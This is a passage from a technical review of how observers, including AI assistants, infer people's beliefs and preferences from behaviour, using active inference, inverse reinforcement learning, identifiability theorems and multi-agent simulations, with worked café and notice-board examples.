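| The same, with a bonus for information | 0.937 | 10 percent |

Nearly all of the correction comes from modelling what the person believes, which a Boltzmann-rational observer can do as well as an active-inference one. Treating information as valuable in itself changes the estimate by less than one percentage point. Even that change is debatable, because a person who guesses also learns on arrival which café is open. If the observer counts this information as a benefit of both plans, its estimate returns to 11 percent.

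An assistant would act differently depending on which of the first two rows it relied on. If it believed the person likes the board, it would route tomorrow's walk past the board. If it believed the person wants coffee and lacks information, it would say which café is open and save them the trip. The first belief is wrong, but a second detour on another day would raise the assistant's confidence in it from 86 percent to 99.7 percent.

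A resource-rational observer can also reach 11 percent by supposing that the person has heard which café is open, but that recalling it would take as much effort as walking three steps. Reading the board then saves one step's worth of effort, and the arithmetic is the same as if the person didn't know. An observer that assumes full knowledge could instead assume that the person's choices are noisier. Lowering the precision from 2 to 0.5 would reduce its estimate from 86 percent to 23. But it would then learn less from every other choice the person makes, including the ones that reveal a real preference.

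Active inference can also lead to the opposite error. Suppose the person has had their coffee and can walk home by either of two equally long paths. One passes the board, but today's news is useless to them. A Boltzmann-rational observer expects someone indifferent to the board to take the path past it half the time. An active-inference observer expects this with probability 2/3, because the odds are e^(ln 2), or two to one. If γ were 2 and each step carried a penalty of 1 nat, the precision per step would be unchanged but the probability would rise to 4/5.

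Now suppose the person does like the board and always walks past it. After one walk, the Boltzmann-rational observer puts the probability that the person likes it at 18 percent, and the active-inference observer puts it at 14 percent. If the news changes daily, the Boltzmann-rational observer needs four walks to raise that probability above 50 percent, and the active-inference observer needs six. Until then, the active-inference observer attributes the walks to curiosity, and an assistant acting on that view might read out the notices to spare the person a walk they enjoy. Experiments are needed to determine which observer comes closer to the way people judge one another.

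### Where the information bonus comes from

The notice board makes active inference look like reward maximisation with a small extra. Several formal results show when that description is right.

Control as inference is the closest relative of active inference in reinforcement learning. The agent assumes it will have acted optimally and infers which actions would make that likely. The framework sets the probability that a step was optimal to exp(reward), which leads to the exponential rule of the Boltzmann model. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference between the two frameworks to where each one encodes value. Control as inference adds a separate variable for optimality and leaves the agent's model of the world unchanged, while active inference builds value into the agent's prior over observations.

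That choice determines how the agent explores. With value in the prior, the objective includes a term for information gain, so the agent looks for observations that will settle its uncertainty, whereas with value in the separate variable it explores only by acting somewhat at random. Millidge and colleagues also tried a variant of active inference with value in the likelihood, the part of the model that links states to observations. In fully observed problems, this variant is identical to control as inference and has no information-gain term. Curiosity in these models therefore depends on where the modeller puts value and doesn't follow from treating planning as inference.

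The two frameworks can still predict nearly the same behaviour, because control as inference penalises ambiguity when observations are unreliable. In the lunch example, subtracting the canteen's ambiguity of 0.611 from its expected log preference of −0.639 gives it a score of −1.250, while the café has no ambiguity and scores −0.916. A control-as-inference agent with a precision of 1 therefore goes to the café with a probability of 58 percent, against 60 percent for the active-inference agent. The control-as-inference agent is avoiding the canteen's unpredictability, whereas the active-inference agent is curious about the kitchen. An observer would have to see a very large number of lunch choices to tell which motive was behind them.

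The boundary also depends on how active inference is derived. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with partial observations. According to a summary in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge and three colleagues have proposed replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, a score they consider more principled. An observer who assumes that people do active inference has to decide which score people minimise.

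### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues show when the two approaches recommend the same action. They sharpen the preferences by letting β grow without limit in C ∝ exp(β × reward). In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that keeps the most future states open and makes observations most informative. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly.

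A fixed sequence of actions is a poor plan, however, because it can't respond to new information. The best way to plan is to start with the last decision, work out the best action for every situation that could arise there, and then move back one decision at a time. The standard active-inference algorithm instead scores whole sequences and adds up the exponentiated scores of all those that begin with the same action, including sequences the agent would abandon as it learned more. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this algorithm is optimal when the agent looks one step ahead, but not when it looks further. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that the agent will also choose well later. It is optimal over any finite number of steps, again with sharp preferences and exact inference.

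The 10 percent in the table assumes that the person plans to read the notice board and then walk to whichever café it names. A standard active-inference agent can't represent that plan. It can only compare "go to the first café" with "go to the board, then to the first café", and in both cases it expects to be wrong half the time. The detour adds two steps, offset only by ln 2 nats of information. The probability that the agent takes the detour is therefore 1/(1 + e⁴/2), or 0.035, and an observer using this model assigns "likes the board" a probability of 76 percent. So the inferences that two observers draw from the same walk can differ almost as much as the first two rows of the table, even if both observers assume active inference.

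The same case illustrates the account of expected free energy in Wei's (2024) *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. (POMDPs are the partially observable decision processes described earlier.) Wei takes the score as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by using it, compared with the Bayes-optimal agent of decision theory. The optimal agent has no special term for information but plans to use whatever it learns. Wei also considers a naive agent that updates its beliefs when observations arrive but plans as if it would never learn anything new. The value of information is the difference in expected reward between the optimal agent and the naive one.

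Expected free energy describes the naive agent with a bonus for information added to its reward. The bonus substitutes for the benefits of learning that the agent fails to foresee. At the notice board, an observer using the naive model assigns a probability of 86 percent to "likes the board". Adding the bonus lowers this to 76 percent, and assuming that the agent plans to use the news lowers it to 11 percent. Knowing which café is open is worth three steps of walking, but the bonus for learning it is worth only 0.35 steps (ln 2 nats divided by 2 nats per step).

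Wei proves a general result about the size of this repair. Let δ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. R is the largest reward, I the average information gain under the optimal policy, and K a bound on how far the agent's experience departs from that of the optimal agent. Not learning can cost the naive agent at most

(K + 1) × δ × R × I / (1 − δ)²

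plus a term that is the same for both agents. For an agent that minimises expected free energy, the limit is lower by (K + 1) × I / (1 − δ). With δ at 0.9 and R at 1, the bonus removes a ninth of the naive agent's information term, and with δ at 0.99 it removes about one percent.

These are upper limits on the loss, so an agent with a smaller limit won't necessarily do better in a particular case. The theorem assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, which Wei describes as conservative. A board that identifies one of two cafés yields 0.69 nats, and it would have to identify one of eight to meet this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the designer has set the preferences so that reward outweighs information.

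If the preferences are too mild, information can distract the agent from its task. Wei shows that when C is proportional to exp(λ × reward), information gain has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward. At 2 nats per step, a person would be equally likely to take or skip a detour of 0.35 steps for useless news, and at 0.1 nats per step, a detour of almost seven steps. Sophisticated inference doesn't remove this problem, because an agent that plans to use what it learns has already counted the practical benefit of information, and the information-gain bonus is added to that.

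Evidence that people explore does not show whether they value information for itself. Da Costa and colleagues cite several studies in which people explored both randomly and deliberately, and kept their options open. They also note that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so a pure reward maximiser who plans well would explore too. The useless detour is better evidence, because only a person who values information for itself, or who likes the board, has a reason to prefer it.

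### Habit, framing and changing tastes

Some regularities in human behaviour appear in none of the three basic rules. Habit is the easiest to restore. In the derivation by Millidge and colleagues, the probability of a plan depends on its score and on a prior probability for the plan itself, which modellers usually make equal for all plans. If it is unequal, the rule becomes

P(plan) ∝ E(plan) × exp( −γ × G(plan) )

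where E(plan) is high for whatever the person usually does. This has the same form as Ortega and Braun's rule with its default p₀, so active inference and the resource-rational model treat habit in nearly the same way. At the notice board, suppose the person's habit alone would take them past it nine times out of ten. Even if they know which café is open, the probability of the detour rises from 0.018 to 0.14, and the probability that they like the board falls from 86 percent to 44. The observer still has to ask where the habit came from, since people often form habits around things they like.

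Framing effects are changes in choice caused by how the options are described. A notice that a café is open nine days in ten gives the same information as one that it is closed one day in ten, but people may react differently. Under all three rules, options with the same consequences have the same value, so the wording makes no difference. An active-inference modeller can treat the two notices as different observations and give each its own entry in A, so that the person draws different conclusions from them. The modeller can also put the wording into C, as if the person liked one notice better. The same choice will often fit both treatments, but the first makes the effect a mistaken belief, which an assistant might correct, and the second makes it a preference, which an assistant should respect.

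The basic rules hold the reward or C fixed, but people's tastes also change. A modeller can let the agent learn C from experience, though the agent may then come to want whatever is familiar, as described earlier. Preferences can also vary within a single task. Shin and colleagues observe that recent studies often use an agent's final goal as its preference at every moment, although near and distant outcomes generally call for different preferences. Their method learns from an expert's demonstrations what the expert prefers in each situation.

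An observer can allow for change without knowing its cause by giving old evidence less weight over time. If there is a 10 percent chance each day that a person starts or stops liking the board, an observer who is 86 percent sure today that the person likes it should be 79 percent sure tomorrow, before seeing anything new. But the rate of change is also an assumption. An observer that sets it too low will keep attributing old tastes to people after they have changed, while one that sets it too high will mistake every lapse for a change in taste.

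## Mathematical limits on reading goals from behaviour

In the notice-board example, a second detour made the mistaken observer more confident. A better observer model would have helped there, but several theorems describe a limit that no amount of data can remove. Different combinations of beliefs, preferences and ways of choosing can predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation. When that happens, an observer cannot tell from behaviour which combination is correct, and the combination is called "not identifiable".

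### Many rewards, one behaviour

Take a case that favours the observer. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows their precision, their discount factor δ and what they believe about the consequences of each action. Only the reward is unknown. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the options, so adding the same amount to every option in a situation changes nothing. The observer can therefore pick any function h that gives each situation s a number, replace the reward r with

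r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × E( h(next situation) ) − h(s)

and predict the same choices.

Suppose a person walks to a café every morning and buys coffee. One reward function that fits this behaviour gives 0 for the walk, 10 for buying coffee and 0 for leaving without it. Ignoring discounting, setting h to 4 at the café and 0 elsewhere produces another, which gives 4 for the walk, 6 for buying coffee and −4 for leaving without it. Both predict exactly the same behaviour. But if roadworks start turning everyone back before the café, setting out earns 0 under the original function and still earns 4 under the altered one. An assistant that had learned the altered function would then send the person on walks that never reach the café.

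According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in the favourable case, but that it persists however rich the data are, and it can still be large. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit the behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If someone skips the gym nine days out of ten, the observer assigns a reward of −0.11 to skipping and −2.30 to going, and so concludes that the person prefers to skip.

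Observers rarely know as much as this case assumes. With ten situations and three actions in each, a full record of behaviour supplies 20 independent probabilities. From these, the observer must infer 30 rewards, a discount factor and 270 numbers describing the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. If the observer leaves a factor out, its effects on behaviour tend to be attributed to the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints. For example, a traveller who doesn't take the night bus because they have never heard of it will appear to dislike it.

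### Simplicity does not separate wants from mistakes

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether this approach would work for inferring preferences. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Their observer knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, but doesn't know R or p. It looks for pairs in which p applied to R gives that behaviour.

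Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward. This makes acting on an inferred reward risky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The proof goes as follows. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the behaviour itself, by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than a plain description of the behaviour. Starting from that description, a few extra lines of code are enough to build each of these pairs:

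- An indifferent planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything. The person wants nothing.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
- An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person always does what they like least.

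These absurd pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applied to the drinker who relapses, they mean that the drinker doesn't care, wanted to relapse, or drinks because they hate drinking. The ordinary explanation, that the drinker wants to stay sober and sometimes fails, needs a description of when and how they fail.

The true pair is the person's actual planner and reward function. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before it plans, the two changes cancel. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity doesn't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

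Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable pair would be only as simple as the absurd ones, so favouring simplicity still wouldn't identify it.

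The weak point in the theorem is the phrase "a few lines". Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The differences in program length also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair would have the shortest program in some contrived language, but a designer would need to know the true pair to choose that language. They also show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above but admit mixtures of them, such as one in which the person is greedy in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

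### Exchanging beliefs for preferences

Active inference partly solves the problem because it specifies the planner and so rules out the anti-greedy one. But an active-inference planner needs a model of the world, and the observer doesn't know which model the person has.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows why that matters. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the unlikely hand. The same call is rational under both goals, even though they are opposites.

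The general result behind such cases is the complete class theorem, which statisticians have known since the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) uses the theorem to show that any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and loss function (negative utility), and adds that this combination is never unique.

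The reason is short. A Bayesian chooses the action a that minimises

Σ p(s) × L(a, s)

where p(s) is the belief in state s and L(a, s) is the loss from taking the action in that state. Multiply each belief by some positive weight and divide the losses in that state by the same weight, and the sum stays the same. (Rescaling the beliefs so that they add up to one doesn't affect which action is best.) *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) describes losses and priors as perfect substitutes in this respect. Someone who always carries an umbrella may think rain likely or may hate getting wet.

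Active-inference papers differ in how strongly they state the theorem. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* keeps the condition of admissibility. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) omits it and asserts that for any behaviour and any preferences, some priors make the behaviour optimal. This is too strong, because if a café is worth at most 2.5 to someone and the alternative is certainly worth 3, no belief about opening hours makes the café the better choice. An observer who sees the person go there has to revise the assumed preferences as well. If beliefs and preferences can both vary, every behaviour is optimal under some combination of them. For example, any behaviour is optimal for a person who is indifferent to everything.

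The theorem gives active inference much of its generality. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) use the exchange to replace cost functions with prior beliefs in the theory of control. Their agent believes that it will move through the world in a way that happens to keep costs low, and its actions make the belief come true. In one example, a car is too weak to drive straight up to a parking place on a hillside, so it must first back up the opposite slope. The model uses a prior belief that the car will end up in the parking place instead of a reward for parking.

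Psychiatry benefits too. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) treat addiction as correct inference from an unhelpful model of the world rather than as a failure to reason. This directs attention to what a patient believes and allows similar behaviour to have different causes. They suggest that low confidence may drive rigid habits in addiction, while high anxiety may drive them in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

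Almost nothing a person does can count against the hypothesis that the brain is a Bayesian observer. Daunizeau and colleagues accept that experiments may be unable to refute it. Experiments can still refute a particular model with particular priors, and Daunizeau and colleagues propose comparing such models, including non-Bayesian ones, by how well they explain the data. But the fact that costs and priors can be exchanged is a serious problem for an AI system that has to act on someone's preferences. Friston and colleagues write that replacing costs with priors resolves this duality "in one sense". That replacement treats both wants and expectations as priors, so the system would still have to work out which of a person's priors are wants.

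### Two reasons to skip a café

A small example shows what can go wrong. A person walks past the café on the left and goes to another place, which is worth 3 to them. A closed café is worth nothing. The observer considers two explanations:

| | Loves the café, expects it to be closed | Mildly likes the café, expects it to be open |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the café if open | 10 | 2.5 |
| Believed probability that it is open | 0.2 | 0.8 |
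| Expected value of going there | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the alternative | 3 | 3 |
| Choice | Alternative | Alternative |
| Best choice if the café is open | Café (10 against 3) | Alternative (3 against 2.5) |

Watching for longer doesn't distinguish the two explanations if the person's beliefs stay the same. A Boltzmann-rational person with a precision of 1 would go to the café on 27 percent of mornings under either explanation, because only the expected value of 2 enters the formula. A value of 100 and a probability of 0.02 would fit just as well. The information bonus in active inference doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because finding out whether the café is open yields 0.50 nats whether the person puts the chance at 0.2 or 0.8. The bonus raises the figure to 38 percent in both cases.

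Suppose an AI system knows the café is open and has to choose for the person. Taking someone who loves the café to the alternative leaves them 7 worse off, while taking someone who mildly likes it to the café leaves them 0.5 worse off. Because the first loss is so much larger, the system should choose the café whenever the probability that the person loves it is above one in fifteen. It can therefore sometimes act sensibly without resolving the ambiguity, but it needs to keep considering both explanations. A system that settled on "mildly likes the café" would choose wrongly for everyone who loves it, and no later choice made with the same beliefs would expose the mistake.

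The system could also tell the person that the café is open. A person who believes this will go in if they love the café and walk on if they only mildly like it. Either way, they get the better outcome, and the system learns from their choice which explanation was right.

### What an observer can add

Every way around the problem adds an assumption that behaviour alone doesn't supply. One is to watch the person in varied environments. In the roadworks example, the two reward functions predicted the same behaviour until the road closed and different behaviour afterwards. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The observer must assume that the person wants the same things in both, chooses by the same known rule and understands how the environments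 differ. If the planner is unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The kind of variation also matters. Raising or lowering the value of the alternative would never separate the two explanations at the café, because both people would respond identically. A change in the odds helps if the person knows about it, for example from a lit sign in the window.

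Daunizeau and colleagues give an example in which the experimenter can choose conditions in advance that help distinguish a person's prior beliefs from their sampling costs. The person estimates the average of a noisy signal and pays for each sample. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the person initially expects an average of zero, and their loss is the squared error plus the cost of the samples. Someone with a prior variance of 0.5 and a cost of 0.01 per sample will stop after eight samples, as will someone with a prior variance of 0.25 and a cost of 0.0069. Their estimates will differ because a smaller prior variance pulls the estimate closer to zero. If the samples average 10, the first person will answer 8 and the second 6.7. If the samples average 0.1, the answers will be 0.08 and 0.067, and small response errors would hide the difference, so the experimenter should use strong signals.

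Even when an agent's goal is known, good data on its behaviour in one environment may be of little use for predicting its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study people observing an AI system, but the mathematics also applies to an AI system observing people. They assume that the observer sees the agent's utility directly and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed environment. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different internal models fit everything the observer has seen. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the treatments now have expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but under the other they have 0.4 and 0.8, which would make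 the agent switch treatments. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out certain choices in a new environment. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old one.

Economists more often assume rational expectations, which lets them estimate a person's beliefs from what actually happens. If the café opens four days in five, they would infer a belief of 0.8 and a value of 2.5. But if the person wrongly thinks it opens one day in five, they value it far more than that, and an assistant relying on rational expectations would steer them away from a café they love. *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) faces the same problem with recorded driving and makes a milder version of the assumption, that drivers' models are reasonably accurate and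 independent of their preferences.

Knowing a person's beliefs does not remove the ambiguity in the reward that arises from h. The standard remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on a story to zero. If the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the players' serves to infer their beliefs about the best direction to aim.

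Asking people is often the easiest remedy. One honest answer to "Do you think the café is open today?" would distinguish the two explanations. But an answer is also behaviour, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework it is part of what the planner produces, so the observer must assume that people answer sincerely and know their own minds. Both assumptions are reasonable for opening hours but much less so for values or biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

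People nevertheless read one another's wants every day, and their readings often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. An AI system could start from the same assumptions. Suppose it knows that one person in ten loves cafés like this one and the rest mildly like them. After any number of mornings its estimate is still one in ten, because both explanations predict every choice equally well. By the one-in-fifteen rule it should choose the café, entirely because of the prior. Such a prior works best for typical people, and typical judgements vary. In one comparison that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

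Strong assumptions can work in practice. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust cite a study by Todd and Wolpin in which a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. They also report that some predictions about new conditions hold under every reward that fits the data, so an observer can rely on them without knowing the true reward. Most of this theory assumes that people optimise. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't, or on telling whether someone who chooses badly is unable to optimise or has irrational beliefs.

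## Simulations in which an agent infers its partner's goals or plans

An observer's assumption about how people choose may be false, but in a simulation the programmer builds both agents and can make the partner choose as the observer assumes. Several groups have used such simulations to study whether an active-inference agent can infer its partner's goals or plans, and what it gains by doing so.

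### Two birds with the same song

Two agents that model each other face a regress. Anna's model of Ben has to include Ben's model of Anna, which includes Anna's model of Ben, and so on. Friston and Frith (2015) avoid this regress in *A Duet for one* by giving both agents the same model of a song that either could be singing.

The agents are simulated songbirds. Each bird's generative model consists of two chaotic systems, a slow one that arranges chirps into songs and a fast one that sets the pitch and loudness of each chirp. Because the systems are chaotic, birds that start with slightly different expectations soon sing completely different songs. Each bird knows how songs unfold but has to infer where in the song they are. The birds take turns, singing for two seconds and then listening for two.

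To sing, a simulated bird predicts the movements of its own vocal organ, and its reflexes produce those movements. At first, the short delay between command and sound caused errors that broke up the song. Friston and Frith fixed this by having the bird give the sound of its own voice about a seventh of the usual weight while singing.

The birds' expectations followed unrelated paths when they were out of earshot. When they could hear each other, their expectations matched by the end of the first listening period, and the listener took up the song where the singer had left off. Friston and Frith offer this as a proof of principle. They show one simulated pair in each condition and don't measure how reliably the birds synchronise.

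They also state that the simulations worked only because both birds had the same generative model. That model doesn't assign the song to either bird, so neither bird represents the other's beliefs as distinct from its own. The simulations therefore rely entirely on the "you are like me" shortcut and fall short of theory of mind.

Friston and Frith expect agents with different models to become more alike as they communicate, since each can predict the other best if they share a model. They add that one agent may change far more than the other, as a pupil does when a teacher explains a new concept. If the agents were an AI system and a person, it would matter a great deal which of them changed more.

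### Pressing the same button

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents that have to infer their goal from each other's movements, whereas the birds in *A Duet for one* have no goal to discover. The agents start at opposite ends of a maze with 21 locations and succeed if they both finish at the red button or both at the blue one. Each agent knows the layout, the starting positions and the effects of every move, but has to infer which buttons the two of them are going to press. It has a built-in rule that the closer its partner is to a button, the more likely the partner is to be heading for it.

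In one simulation, both agents began with equal belief in "both red" and "both blue". They carried their beliefs over between trials, but Maisto and colleagues capped these at 70 percent so that the agents could still revise them. In 100 runs of 15 trials, the agents' beliefs first drifted apart and then settled on one colour, and from then on they succeeded almost every time. In a comparison simulation without the link between positions and goals, the agents still learned after each trial whether they had won, but they kept switching between colours and succeeded much less often. Maisto and colleagues didn't test a simpler rule, such as copying whichever agent moves first.

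In the other simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that only the red button would win. The short route to it takes three moves and passes through a junction next to both buttons, so the follower can't tell where the leader is going until the last move. The long route takes five moves around the edge of the maze and makes sense only for someone heading to red. Over 100 runs, the leader strongly favoured the long route in the first five trials, but from about the tenth it was more likely to take the short one. When Maisto and colleagues removed the information term from expected free energy, the leader took the long route less often and the pair's success rate rose more slowly. They report a similar pattern in an earlier study of people in the same maze, who preferred the short route only when they thought the follower was nearly certain of the goal.

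Information gain normally reduces an agent's own uncertainty, but here it also makes the leader helpful because the leader's model has one variable for the joint goal. The leader is sure that it will press red, but it initially considers "both red" and "I press red and my partner presses blue" equally likely. The follower's uncertainty therefore appears in the leader's model as the leader's own uncertainty, which the long route reduces. This helpfulness depends on giving the agents a shared goal variable. An assistant that represented only the user's goal would get no such bonus for making its own plans clear.

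The long route could mislead an observer in the same way as the detour to the notice board. An observer that expected everyone to take the shortest route would conclude that the leader likes walking around the edge of the maze.

### Two agents on a ring

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, separate the benefit to the agent that does the inferring from the benefit to the pair. Their two agents live on a ring of 60 cells and don't know which cells they are in. Both can detect a chemical signal from food, but the strong agent does so far more reliably than the weak one (the parameter for the strength of this sense is 0.99 for the strong agent and 0.05 for the weak one). Each agent can see how far away the other is and which way it has just moved. Each wants to reach either of two targets, a shared one or its own.

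Each agent also knows its partner's desires in advance. In this model, an agent with theory of mind uses those desires and its partner's movements to infer where the partner is, and from that where it is itself. For example, if the strong agent stops moving, it has probably reached a target. Only the weak agent has theory of mind, because its own movements are too random for the strong agent to learn anything from them. For goal alignment, the programmer removes the private targets from both agents' desires.

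Kaufmann and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 180 times, from starting points all around the ring:

| | Private targets kept | Private targets removed |
|---|---|---|
| **No theory of mind** | The weak agent is slow and inaccurate | The pair does better, but the weak agent does worse than with theory of mind alone |
| **Theory of mind in the weak agent** | The weak agent improves, but the pair does not | Both the weak agent and the pair improve |

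In a typical run with both abilities, the strong agent located itself after 25 to 50 steps and the weak agent after about 150.

The benefit of goal alignment to the pair follows partly from how the pair is scored. The score measures how close the agents end up to the shared target, and goal alignment removes their private targets, the only other places they want to go. The model with theory of mind alone is more informative. The weak agent got better at reaching its targets, but the pair's score did not improve because theory of mind did not make either agent more interested in the shared target, and both still went to private targets about half the time.

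Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that an agent relying too much on its partner can adopt the partner's confident mistakes. They compare this to the blind leading the blind.

### Planning with a model of the partner's beliefs

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to theory of mind in the strict sense. Its agent has beliefs about its own situation and the world, and separately estimates the other agent's situation and what the other agent believes about the world. It can therefore represent a partner who is missing a fact, such as the person who doesn't know that the café's kitchen is broken.

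The agent plans with an extended version of sophisticated inference, the recursive method described earlier. It builds a tree of possible futures in five steps. In the simulations, the agent with theory of mind is red and its partner is purple.

1. Red considers each action that purple could take and gives it a probability, based on red's estimate of purple's beliefs and goals. Actions with a lower expected free energy for purple are more probable.
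2. For each of these actions, red updates its own beliefs about the world to include the expected effects, and then scores its own possible actions.
3. For each pair of actions, red predicts what it would observe and what it would then believe.
4. Red predicts what purple would observe, using purple's position and red's own beliefs about the world, and updates its estimate of purple's beliefs.
5. Red passes the scores back from the ends of the branches to the start, averages them over purple's possible actions and chooses its own next action.

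To plan another time step, red repeats the process from step 1 at the end of each branch. If each agent has nine possible actions, the two have 81 combinations of actions at each time step and 531,441 over three, before red considers what each agent might observe. The program therefore drops improbable branches. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

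They tested the method on two tasks in a three-by-three grid, where each agent can always see the other's location. In the first task, the agents start in opposite corners and want to swap places. The shortest path for both runs through the centre, and if they enter the same cell, they are stuck there permanently. Without theory of mind, both agents headed for the centre and collided. With theory of mind, the red agent predicted that the purple one would go through the centre and went around it, so both reached their goals, even though the red agent had no explicit preference for avoiding collisions. Matsumura and colleagues had already addressed a similar problem with agents that use their own model to imagine the other's situation, but that method was specific to navigation.

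In the second task, apples can grow in the top and bottom rows, with a 25 percent chance per time step. Both agents know of one apple in the bottom-right corner and start equally far from it. Without theory of mind, red chose to go there with a probability of 1.0, and purple got the apple. With theory of mind, red expected purple to take that apple and chose to explore another cell with a probability of 0.95. Both agents ate, although red was partly lucky, since it hadn't known whether the other cell would have an apple.

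In both tasks, Pitliya and colleagues gave red knowledge of purple's goals and a fixed model of how purple works, so red didn't have to learn those goals. They report illustrative runs instead of averages and call for tests across many random seeds with statistical comparisons. The comparison agent was also weak because, in the corner task, it treated its partner's moves as random and gave each of the four moves available from a corner a probability of one quarter. An agent that simply expected its partner to take the shortest path would also have avoided the collision.

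Neither task required red to represent purple's beliefs separately from its own, which is the feature that sets this method apart. When red made its crucial first move, both agents knew the same things, so red could have predicted purple just as well by assuming that purple shared all its beliefs. In a better test, red would see the apple disappear while purple was looking elsewhere. Red should then expect purple to walk to the empty corner anyway. Psychologists use the same kind of test to find out whether young children understand that other people can hold false beliefs.

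### Learning about an unfamiliar partner

More recent simulations, including the one by Albarracin and colleagues, leave the agent to work out more about its partner during play.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes flips a player's move, so a partner that defects may have meant to cooperate. The agent knows the payoffs and the true error rate, but it has to infer what its partner intended on each turn and learn how the partner tends to respond. The paper compares this agent with an active-inference agent that assumes every move was intended.

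Bayes' rule determines how forgiving the agent should be. If the error rate is ε and the agent's prior probability that its partner means to cooperate is p, the probability that a defection was a slip is

pε / ( pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε) )

A single defection is more likely than not to be an accident only if p, the agent's prior probability that its partner has good intentions, is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 10 percent, the agent must already be more than 90 percent sure of its partner's good intentions to treat the defection as a probable accident.

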